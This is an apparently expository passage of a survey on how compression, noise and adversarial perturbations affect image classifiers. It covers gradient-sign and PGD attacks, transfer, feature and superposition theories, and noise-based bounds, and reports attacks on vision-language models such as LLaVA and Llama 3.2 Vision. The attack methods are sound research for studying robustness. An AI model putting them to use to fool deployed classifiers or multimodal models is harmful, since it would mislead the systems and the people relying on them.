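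Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, warn that details in a compressed image can look flawless yet differ in meaning from the original. They sort these errors, which they call miscompressions, into three types and add a "high impact" flag for those that alter symbols. For example, if compression changed a digit on a number plate, neither a person nor a classifier could tell from the decoded image alone that the digit was wrong, whereas a smeared digit would look unreliable. PSNR does not distinguish well between a changed digit and a smeared one either.

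Learned codecs leave statistical traces. JPEG AI, a recent standard for learned compression, alters the correlations between colour channels. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) reports that a simple classifier using one measure of these correlations distinguished compressed from uncompressed photographs with 85.6% accuracy at 0.06 bits per pixel, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 71.0% at 2 bits per pixel, where the encoder can keep much more of the original detail.

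### Effects on classifiers

JPEG compression is one of the milder common corruptions for an ordinary network. Yin and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without added noisy or compressed images, and averaged its accuracy over the five severities of each distortion. They applied the distortions in memory instead of using the published ImageNet-C files, so the noisy images were not also JPEG-compressed.

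| Images | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% |
| Changed in brightness | 69.8% |
| JPEG compression | 66.3% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% |
| Zoom blur | 36.6% |

Of the twelve corruptions in this test, only the change in brightness lowered accuracy less than JPEG compression did. Gaussian noise lowered it by 31 percentage points, compared with 10 for JPEG.

The gap between 66.3% and 44.9% reflects both the kind and the amount of distortion, because the benchmark's severities are not matched in size. It therefore does not show that networks tolerate compression better than noise of the same size. The standard noise levels for full-sized images run from a PSNR of about 22 dB down to 8 dB, before clipping. Even the weakest noise produces a larger error than the compression in Aydemir and colleagues' most heavily compressed example, which has a PSNR of 23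 dB. On an ordinary photograph, JPEG could hardly produce an error as large as the strongest noise. At that level (σ = 0.38), noise typically changes a pixel by 97 levels, while JPEG's error in a block is limited by the detail the block contained, apart from the error in its average.

JPEG compression reduced accuracy more on small images. Yin and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 96.3% on clean images to 80.1% under JPEG, and eight of the fifteen corruptions in that test reduced its accuracy less. The benchmark uses different settings for small images, so this drop is not directly comparable with the one on larger images. Still, a 32 × 32 image contains only sixteen brightness blocks and, with subsampling, four blocks for each colour channel, so an error that fills one block covers a large part of the object.

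JPEG compression seems to distort the low frequencies in an image as well as the high ones. Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of an ImageNet network that kept only about the lowest fifth of the frequencies in each direction. If JPEG harmed only the higher frequencies, it should have barely affected this network's accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 70.8% on clean images to 56.9% under JPEG, a larger drop than the unfiltered network's. One likely reason is that strong compression also rounds the average brightness of each block coarsely, which causes errors that include low frequencies, and these pass through the filter. On CIFAR-10, however, a filter of this kind raised accuracy under JPEG from 80.1% to 84.1%.

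### Foundation models

Many recent systems build a classifier on a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that turns an image into a vector called an embedding. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far nine everyday edits move the embeddings of six such models. Four belong to OpenAI's CLIP family and two to Meta's DINO v2 family, which were trained on images without captions or labels. The edits included JPEG compression at qualities from 30 to 70 and Gaussian noise with σ from 0.02 to 0.10.

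Every embedding has length 1, so they all lie on a sphere. For each picture and each kind of edit, Liu and colleagues took five evenly spaced strengths and found the smallest ball that contained the resulting embeddings. They call its radius the DivergenceRadius. The radius is 0 if the edit never changes the embedding and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly around the sphere.

Under JPEG, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for the CLIP model ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINO v2 model of the same design and size. A radius of 0.084 means that no two of a picture's embeddings are more than about 10 degrees apart. Defocus blur, however, moved DINO v2's embeddings further than CLIP's, with radii of 0.146 and 0.108 respectively. For every edit and dataset, CLIP's vision transformers had smaller radii than its convolutional networks of similar size.

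These shifts reduce accuracy somewhat. Liu and colleagues tested two classifiers on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. One used CLIP to pick the label whose text embedding best matched the picture. The other was a simple classifier trained on top of the larger DINO v2 model, ViT-g/14.

| Dataset and model | Clean | JPEG | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 68.4% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
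| ImageNet, DINO v2 | 86.6% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| Food101, CLIP | 92.0% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Food101, DINO v2 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 89.7% |

On ImageNet, JPEG did more harm than noise, the reverse of the result for ResNet-50. The strengths of the distortions explain at least part of the reversal. Noise with σ between 0.02 and 0.10 has a PSNR between 34 and 20 dB, so most of it is weaker than the mildest noise in ImageNet-C for full-sized images. But strength cannot explain all of it, because with the same settings on Food101, noise did more harm than JPEG for both classifiers. Which distortion is worse therefore depends on the task as well as the strength. In a third task, estimating the distance to each point in a picture of a room, JPEG and noise each raised DINO v2's root-mean-square error from 0.35 to 0.37.

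Edits that moved the embeddings further tended to reduce accuracy more. Over the nine edits, the correlation between the average radius and the average drop in accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the dataset and classifier. Nine edits are a small sample, but within a given kind of edit, pictures whose embeddings moved further were also misclassified more often. Measuring the radius requires no labels, so once a smaller labelled set has established the relationship, the radius can be used to estimate how much compression will reduce a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled pictures.

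## Adversarial perturbations

Unlike noise or compression error, an adversarial perturbation comes from the classifier itself, usually through the same mathematics that trained it.

### An optimisation problem

A network learns by reducing a loss, L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for its internal parameters, x for an image and y for the correct label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training changes θ to lower the loss, whereas an attack leaves θ alone and changes the image to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as

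maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) instead. A fixed budget is more convenient for testing than Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest successful change, because the same limit applies to every image and the tester only has to count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

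Attacks on deep networks use the gradient ∇ₓL to search for a good δ, because no formula gives the best one. The gradient is a vector with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. One backward pass through the network computes all the entries.

### The gradient-sign method and its repeated form

For a small enough perturbation, the loss rises by approximately g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where g is the gradient. An L∞ budget limits each entry of δ separately, so the best choice is to move every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

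δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the L∞ solution, ε·sign(g), as the fast gradient sign method, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. If the L2 norm is limited to ε instead, the perturbation with the largest predicted rise in loss is εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Suppose g = (2, −1, 2) and ε = 0.03. The L∞ solution is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), with a predicted rise in loss of 0.15. The L2 solution is (0.02, −0.01, 0.02), with a predicted rise of 0.09.

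In 2014, a single-step perturbation with ε = 0.25 caused a linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of altered MNIST digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits changed by this much because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

The prediction is exact only for a linear model. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

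xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π brings the image back within the budget. For L∞, it clips each pixel value to the allowed range. If a pixel starts at level 100 with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. The search often starts from a random point within the budget.

A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. To test whether it does, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few images from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses for each image were all similar, which led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The solutions for each image were far apart, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. An image therefore has a great many different adversarial perturbations that are about equally harmful.

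### Full access and transfer

Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning that they assume full access to the network, because computing the gradient requires its parameters. An attacker without access can compute the perturbation on a stand-in network and hope that it also fools the target. The attacker can also send the target many slightly different images and keep the changes that lower its confidence. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, report an average success rate of 99% for an attack of this kind.

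Mądry and colleagues measured how much an attacker's access to a network matters. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that was 87.3% accurate on clean images. The table gives its accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Computed on the target | Computed on an independently trained copy | Computed on a copy trained only on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
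| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | not reported | not reported |

Perturbations made using the ordinarily trained copy barely affected the target network, although the two had the same architecture. Testing with only those perturbations would have given a robust accuracy of 86%, nearly twice the target's accuracy under the strongest attack in the table.

Transferred examples can also reveal that an attack is weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on gradient-sign examples. It then misclassified 17.9% of the examples computed on itself but 19.6% of those computed on an older network. An attacker with full access could also have used the older network's perturbations, so the worst-case error rate was at least 19.6%. The single-step attack on the trained network had therefore missed errors within the perturbation budget.

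### A pattern that only looks like noise

An adversarial perturbation usually looks like random speckle when it is amplified enough to be visible. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a model, the signs of its weights form the most harmful L∞ perturbation. A person looking at this pattern would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s, but adding or subtracting it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

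The linear classifier has the same gradient direction for every image of a 3, so one pattern works on all of them. In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so a perturbation computed for one photograph may have little effect on another. Retraining the network also changes the gradient, which is why perturbations transfer only partly to the retrained network.

The choice of norm affects how an adversarial perturbation is distributed across pixels. One gradient-sign step changes every pixel value by exactly ε, except where clipping limits the change or the gradient is zero. Gaussian noise makes many tiny changes and a few large ones. The changes in an L2 perturbation also vary in size, but the largest occur where the classifier is most sensitive. At ε = 4/255, a gradient-sign perturbation gives the image a PSNR of about 36 dB, which is ordinary for a compressed photograph.

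### Is the perturbation high-frequency?

Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine detail. Many researchers have assumed that they do, because people hardly notice them and early defences that blurred or compressed the image seemed to work.

Yin and colleagues ran PGD against two CIFAR-10 networks and averaged the Fourier spectra of the successful perturbations. For the ordinary network, the energy was spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, as it is in Gaussian noise, so the perturbations were high-frequency only compared with photographs. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of a natural image.

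Lower frequencies can also do harm, which the even spread does not rule out. Yin and colleagues also added single waves of a fixed L2 norm to the images, and the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker restricted to low frequencies should therefore still find errors easily, which is one reason to doubt defences that only remove fine detail.

Findings on CIFAR-10 about the frequencies of adversarial perturbations do not generalize well to other datasets. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected the network's highest score. Higher frequencies had the most effect on ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, while low to middle frequencies had the most effect on those trained on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet, even without adversarial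 training. Adversarial training on these two datasets concentrated the effect further in that range. Attacks confined to one frequency at a time showed the same contrast between the datasets.

A training experiment in the same paper suggests why. When Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. An attacker gains more from perturbing low frequencies when the network relies on them more.

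If so, changing the network but keeping the dataset should also shift the spectrum of the perturbations. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by training networks on images that contained only low frequencies. Perturbations against these networks shifted towards low frequencies, and on two of the datasets they fell mostly within a square region of the spectrum similar to the one the training filter kept. The filtering gave no protection against attack. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on filtered images had an accuracy of 92.03% on clean images and 0.05% under 20 steps of PGD.

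The type of network may also matter. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) tested three vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with four common attacks, and the perturbations were harmful mainly at low to middle frequencies. Maiya and colleagues, however, saw similar behaviour across the architectures they tried and attributed it to the dataset alone.

Even for a fixed network and image, a perturbation's frequency content depends on the attack method. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a search that adjusts the compact code from which a generative model produces an image, rather than the pixels. The model's decoder produces smooth changes, so the perturbations are strongly low-frequency, while attacks that follow the pixel gradient keep more high-frequency energy. Maiya and colleagues point out that the sign function turns some low-frequency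 content into high-frequency content, so perturbations from L∞ attacks can look finer-grained than the gradients used to compute them.

The method of measurement also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues used wavelets to split clean and attacked images into frequency bands, then compared the two versions of each band. The versions differed most in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. But a band that holds little of the photograph's energy will differ a lot even if the perturbation is spread evenly, so this comparison reflects the photograph as well as the attack.

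Adversarial perturbations have no characteristic spectrum. Yin and colleagues call the study of their statistics "not a well defined problem", since those statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbations. A measured spectrum describes only the specific attack, network and dataset used.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

A gradient shows which direction of change harms a network's predictions, but not why a well-trained network has such directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these directions correspond to faint patterns in images that help to predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns whether or not people can see them.

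"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker adds to each image the allowed perturbation δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. A useful feature that isn't robustly useful is non-robust. It helps classify clean images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

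In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, and saved the image under that label. For example, a picture of a dog might be perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat", although a person would still call it a dog. They trained a new network on only these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

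| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the true one, labelled as that class | 43.7% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most persuasive because the visible content of those images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call normal dogs cats. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for normal images.

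This account also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images from the last row. The designs that learned most from them were also most often fooled by perturbations transferred from the original network.

The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish perturbations that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one particular trained network. They told the two apart by training four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. A perturbation is a bug if it leaves the outputs of these four almost unchanged; if it changes them too, it has probably altered a pattern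 in the data.

Perturbations that use predictive patterns and those that exploit bugs respond differently to small edits. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to images from an ordinary PGD attack, and 95.1% kept their false label. When they made the same edits to images with perturbations built to avoid transferring, only 3.9% kept the false label, and the network gave 85.7% their original label again. The share of each kind depends on the perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets, while most attacks at larger budgets used predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues expect many perturbations to be a mixture.

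The work of Crawford and colleagues also weakens a second result from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had built training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the resulting network had 2.0% accuracy against adversarial perturbations of size 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

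### Features that share units

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store what they learn. A layer with n units can represent n features without overlap, each as a direction at right angles to the others. Networks seem to represent many more than n features by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates those that overlap with it, an effect called interference.

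Interference between features stays small on normal images, where few features are active at once. An attacker can make it large by weakly activating many features that overlap the same target feature. For example, if 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target, as much as if the target were present at full strength. Since the 100 features may have nothing in common except this overlap, the perturbation would look meaningless.

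Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, using a toy network that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, with one marked exception when features formed opposite pairs. Making the network more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition.

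Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from a real network. Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in an image classifier, so they compared versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The activity of the more robust versions was easier to rebuild, as expected if they had less superposition. This measure is indirect, and the result shows only that robustness may affect superposition, not the reverse.

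In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) predict the direction of adversarial perturbations more exactly. In their toy network, a matrix Wₑ compresses the input into a few units, and a vector w for each class is used to compute that class's score from those units. The most effective L2 perturbation from class j to class k is proportional to Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). Perturbations found by PGD matched this direction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0.

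That match is limited evidence because the network is linear. The formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a method that follows gradients ought to find it. Stronger evidence comes from a control experiment in which the network had as many units as classes and no longer needed superposition. None of the 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the true class.

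The toy network also supports the idea that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. When the input features were unrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

In real vision transformers, the effect depends on how tightly the network squeezes its features. Stevinson and colleagues used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two units and 0.16 when they had ten. Without an added bottleneck, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.79 depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. Interference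 in the final layer therefore explains little about the less constrained networks, though it could still matter in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

The two explanations can both be true, since one concerns the data and the other how the network encodes it, but they differ on what would fix the problem. According to Stevinson and colleagues, a feature that is brittle in one network could be robust in another that stored it separately. Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks rely on some patterns so faint that a change within the budget can reverse them. If so, storing those patterns separately would not protect the network.

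### How vulnerable current models are

Ordinary image classifiers have essentially no resistance to an attacker with full access to the model, at the usual perturbation sizes. When Huang and colleagues attacked ordinary ResNet-18 networks with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy fell from 94.43% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, from 74.95% to 0.0% on CIFAR-100, and from 60.48% to 0.0% on TinyImageNet.

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, are harder to assess. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, open models from 2023 and 2024. They used PGD with full access to the models and tested them on 500 questions about photographs.

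| L∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

At 4/255, Llama's accuracy fell by 10.4 points, its largest drop. These figures look far better than those for ordinary classifiers, but the attack was probably weak. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the best attack can't rise with the budget, yet Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the photograph with any image, including a blank one, and LLaVA still got 51.4% right. Some questions can be answered by guessing, and the scoring accepted partial matches, but the limit on the perturbation can't explain the remaining accuracy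 because a budget this large protects none of the picture.

Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama was more robust than LLaVA because it lost fewer percentage points of accuracy at large perturbation budgets. However, Llama's starting accuracy was 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up. At a budget of 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its starting accuracy, compared with 10% for LLaVA.

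Other attacks on such models have been much more effective. Fox and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Schlarmann and Hein fully controlled the captions written by another open model, OpenFlamingo, with a budget of only 1/255. They also cite a transfer attack from the same year that succeeded in 45% of attempts against GPT-4V, whose parameters are secret.

More recent models sometimes change their answers after simple edits that were not computed to fool them. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Wani, Suglia and colleagues tested the Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA families with such edits. Shifting the picture changed 6.2% of the answers from a small Qwen3-VL model, rotating it changed 12.2%, and writing a different answer on it changed 19.2%. For 37.6% of the images, at least one edit changed the answer. These edits do not use the model's gradient, so the figures do not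 measure its resistance to an attack such as PGD.

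## Why distortions of equal size do unequal damage

Norms and PSNR measure a perturbation's size but not its direction relative to the decision boundary, and direction accounts for most of the difference in damage. The effect is easy to calculate for a linear classifier.

### A linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the products to get a score, and chooses between two labels by comparing the score with a threshold. If w is the vector of weights, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + ….

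Suppose a model's weights are w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and each pixel value can change by 0.01. An attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, so every product of weight and change is positive and the score rises by 0.06. Changes with random signs partly cancel. For example, the signs (+, +, −, +) change the score by 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.02.

The gap widens as the number of pixels grows. A sign perturbation with budget ε shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Gaussian noise shifts it by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. If the weights are of similar size, ‖w‖₁ grows in proportion to the number of pixel values d, but ‖w‖₂ only in proportion to √d.

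For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, ‖w‖₁ is about 310 times ‖w‖₂. The table gives the resulting shifts as multiples of ‖w‖₂.

| Perturbation | L2 length | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.08 | 31.0 | 0.08 (standard deviation) |
| Sign perturbation, ε = 4/255 | 6.1 | 4.86 |
| Sign perturbation, ε = 0.08 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
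| Perturbation parallel to w | 31.0 | 31.0 |

The sign perturbation with ε = 4/255 is only a fifth as long as the noise, but it shifts the score by 61 times the standard deviation of the shift caused by noise. If an image's score is three of those standard deviations from the threshold, noise changes the label in about one draw in 740, while the sign perturbation moves the score 20 times the distance to the threshold. A perturbation as long as the noise, but in the most harmful direction, shifts the score by √d = 388 of those standard deviations.

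The difference in damage comes from the angle between δ and w. A typical noise vector is within about 0.15 degrees of a right angle to w, so it moves the image almost parallel to the decision boundary. The sign perturbation is about 37 degrees from w.

These figures depend on the weights being spread over the whole image. If the classifier used only 1% of the pixel values, with weights of equal size, the sign perturbation with ε = 4/255 would shift the score by 7.6 standard deviations of the noise instead of 61.

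JPEG error doesn't depend on the classifier, so nothing aligns it with w. At a PSNR of 36 dB, the error is about as long as the 4/255 sign perturbation. If it pointed in a random direction, it would typically shift the score by 0.016‖w‖₂, about 1/300 of the 4.86‖w‖₂ shift from the sign perturbation.

The direction of JPEG error, however, is only partly arbitrary. If h is the discarded detail, δ is roughly −h, so the score changes by about −w·h, which cancels the detail's contribution. The score of a classifier that relies on fine detail will therefore fall more than the calculation for an arbitrary direction suggests. The error will also overlap more with w if the classifier gives large weights to the frequencies that JPEG changes most. Shuffling the error, as Dziugaite and colleagues did, can thus change its effect without changing its length.

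### Random directions and random subspaces

Let r be the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's label for a given image, and let d be the number of pixel values in the image. If the classifier is linear, a perturbation in a random direction needs a length of about r√d to change the label, because only about 1/√d of the movement is towards the decision boundary. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this is about 388 times the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The decision boundary of a deep network is curved, so this calculation might not apply to it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out when it does in *Robustness of classifiers*.

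Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who has to build the perturbation from m random patterns, mixed in any proportions. These mixtures form a random subspace of m dimensions. On average, the subspace contains a fraction m/d of the squared length of w, so the smallest successful perturbation in it has a length of about

r√(d/m)

If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length. A perturbation can therefore be mostly random and still do far more harm than noise of the same length. The estimate is rough for a single random direction, because some directions lie much closer to w than others, but it is accurate once m reaches a few hundred.

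For a curved boundary, the same result holds up to constant factors if the boundary is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. At each point they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. When m is large, their condition is approximately

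κr ≤ 0.2 m/d

The ratio m/d appears because a search in a random subspace moves a long way parallel to the boundary. Over a distance t, a boundary with curvature κ bends by about κt²/2. With t = r√(d/m), the bend is about κr²d/(2m), which is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d.

This condition is demanding. When m is 1% of d, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times r. For a single random direction in a 224 × 224 image, the radius would have to be more than 750,000 times r. The condition applies separately to the boundary between the image's class and each nearby class, so sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

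Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks: LeNet on MNIST, LeNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the smallest perturbation they could find in a random subspace with the smallest anywhere. When m was between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the ratio of the first to the second averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m). Individual images varied more, especially on MNIST, where the standard deviation reached 0.34.

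The agreement suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat at this scale, but it does not establish the curvature condition for a single random direction. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. The curvature they estimated from some slices was low enough to meet the condition for m = d/1000, which on ImageNet is about 150 dimensions rather than one.

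According to a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a network's decision boundary is highly curved in some slices of the input space and mostly flat in others. In most random slices the boundary is far from the image, even though it is very close in adversarial directions.

The patterns need not look like noise, either. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", using about one pattern for every 228 pixel values. The perturbation was too faint to see in the altered photograph, which the network labelled "pineapple".

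### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues used the error rate on noisy copies of an image to predict the distance to its nearest adversarial example. They assumed that the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary.

Let D be the distance from the clean image to the boundary. Noise causes an error only if its component towards the boundary exceeds D. That component is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than z. Solving for D gives

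D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This formula does not depend on the number of pixels, but the typical length of the noise, σ√d, does. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. On a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17.

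A lower error rate moves the nearest error away only slowly, as the formula shows for σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 | 12 |

Cutting the error rate under noise from 10% to one in a million less than quadruples the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5.0 away. Nobody could confirm an error rate that low by testing random samples.

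The predicted distance can correspond to a tiny change in a full-sized image. With σ = 0.08 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.186. For a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, an attacker could cross the boundary by changing only the pixel values with the largest weights, about 5% of the total, by one level out of 255.

Ford and colleagues compared the half-space formula with results from several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted. The search stopped at an L2 distance of 1, so the comparison excludes images whose nearest error is farther away.

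Two images show how much the fit can vary. For the first, a CIFAR-10 picture, a targeted attack found an error 0.159 away. Ford and colleagues give a predicted distance of 0.081 and an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04. These two figures do not match, since an error rate of 0.21% gives a predicted distance of 0.115, while a distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%. The error the attack found was farther away than either prediction.

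The second image is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that label were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. However, an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with "indri" were also flat, about 38% of noisy copies would lie beyond it, but the paper does not report how many did.

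A clearer exception is the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. It withstands small L∞ perturbations, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, a network can ignore small changes by first rounding each pixel to black or white. Ford and colleagues attribute the exception to such thresholding, which makes the network far from linear.

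### What the isoperimetric bound proves

The half-space formula is exact only for a flat boundary, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for every classifier. The ordinary isoperimetric inequality is that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. The Gaussian version uses probability instead of area. Among all error sets that contain a given share of the noisy images, a half-space has the smallest share of noisy images within any given distance of it.

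Ford and colleagues derive the following bound. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and μ is less than one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.23 of an error. This limit holds for any network, however curved its boundary, and only a lower error rate can increase it.

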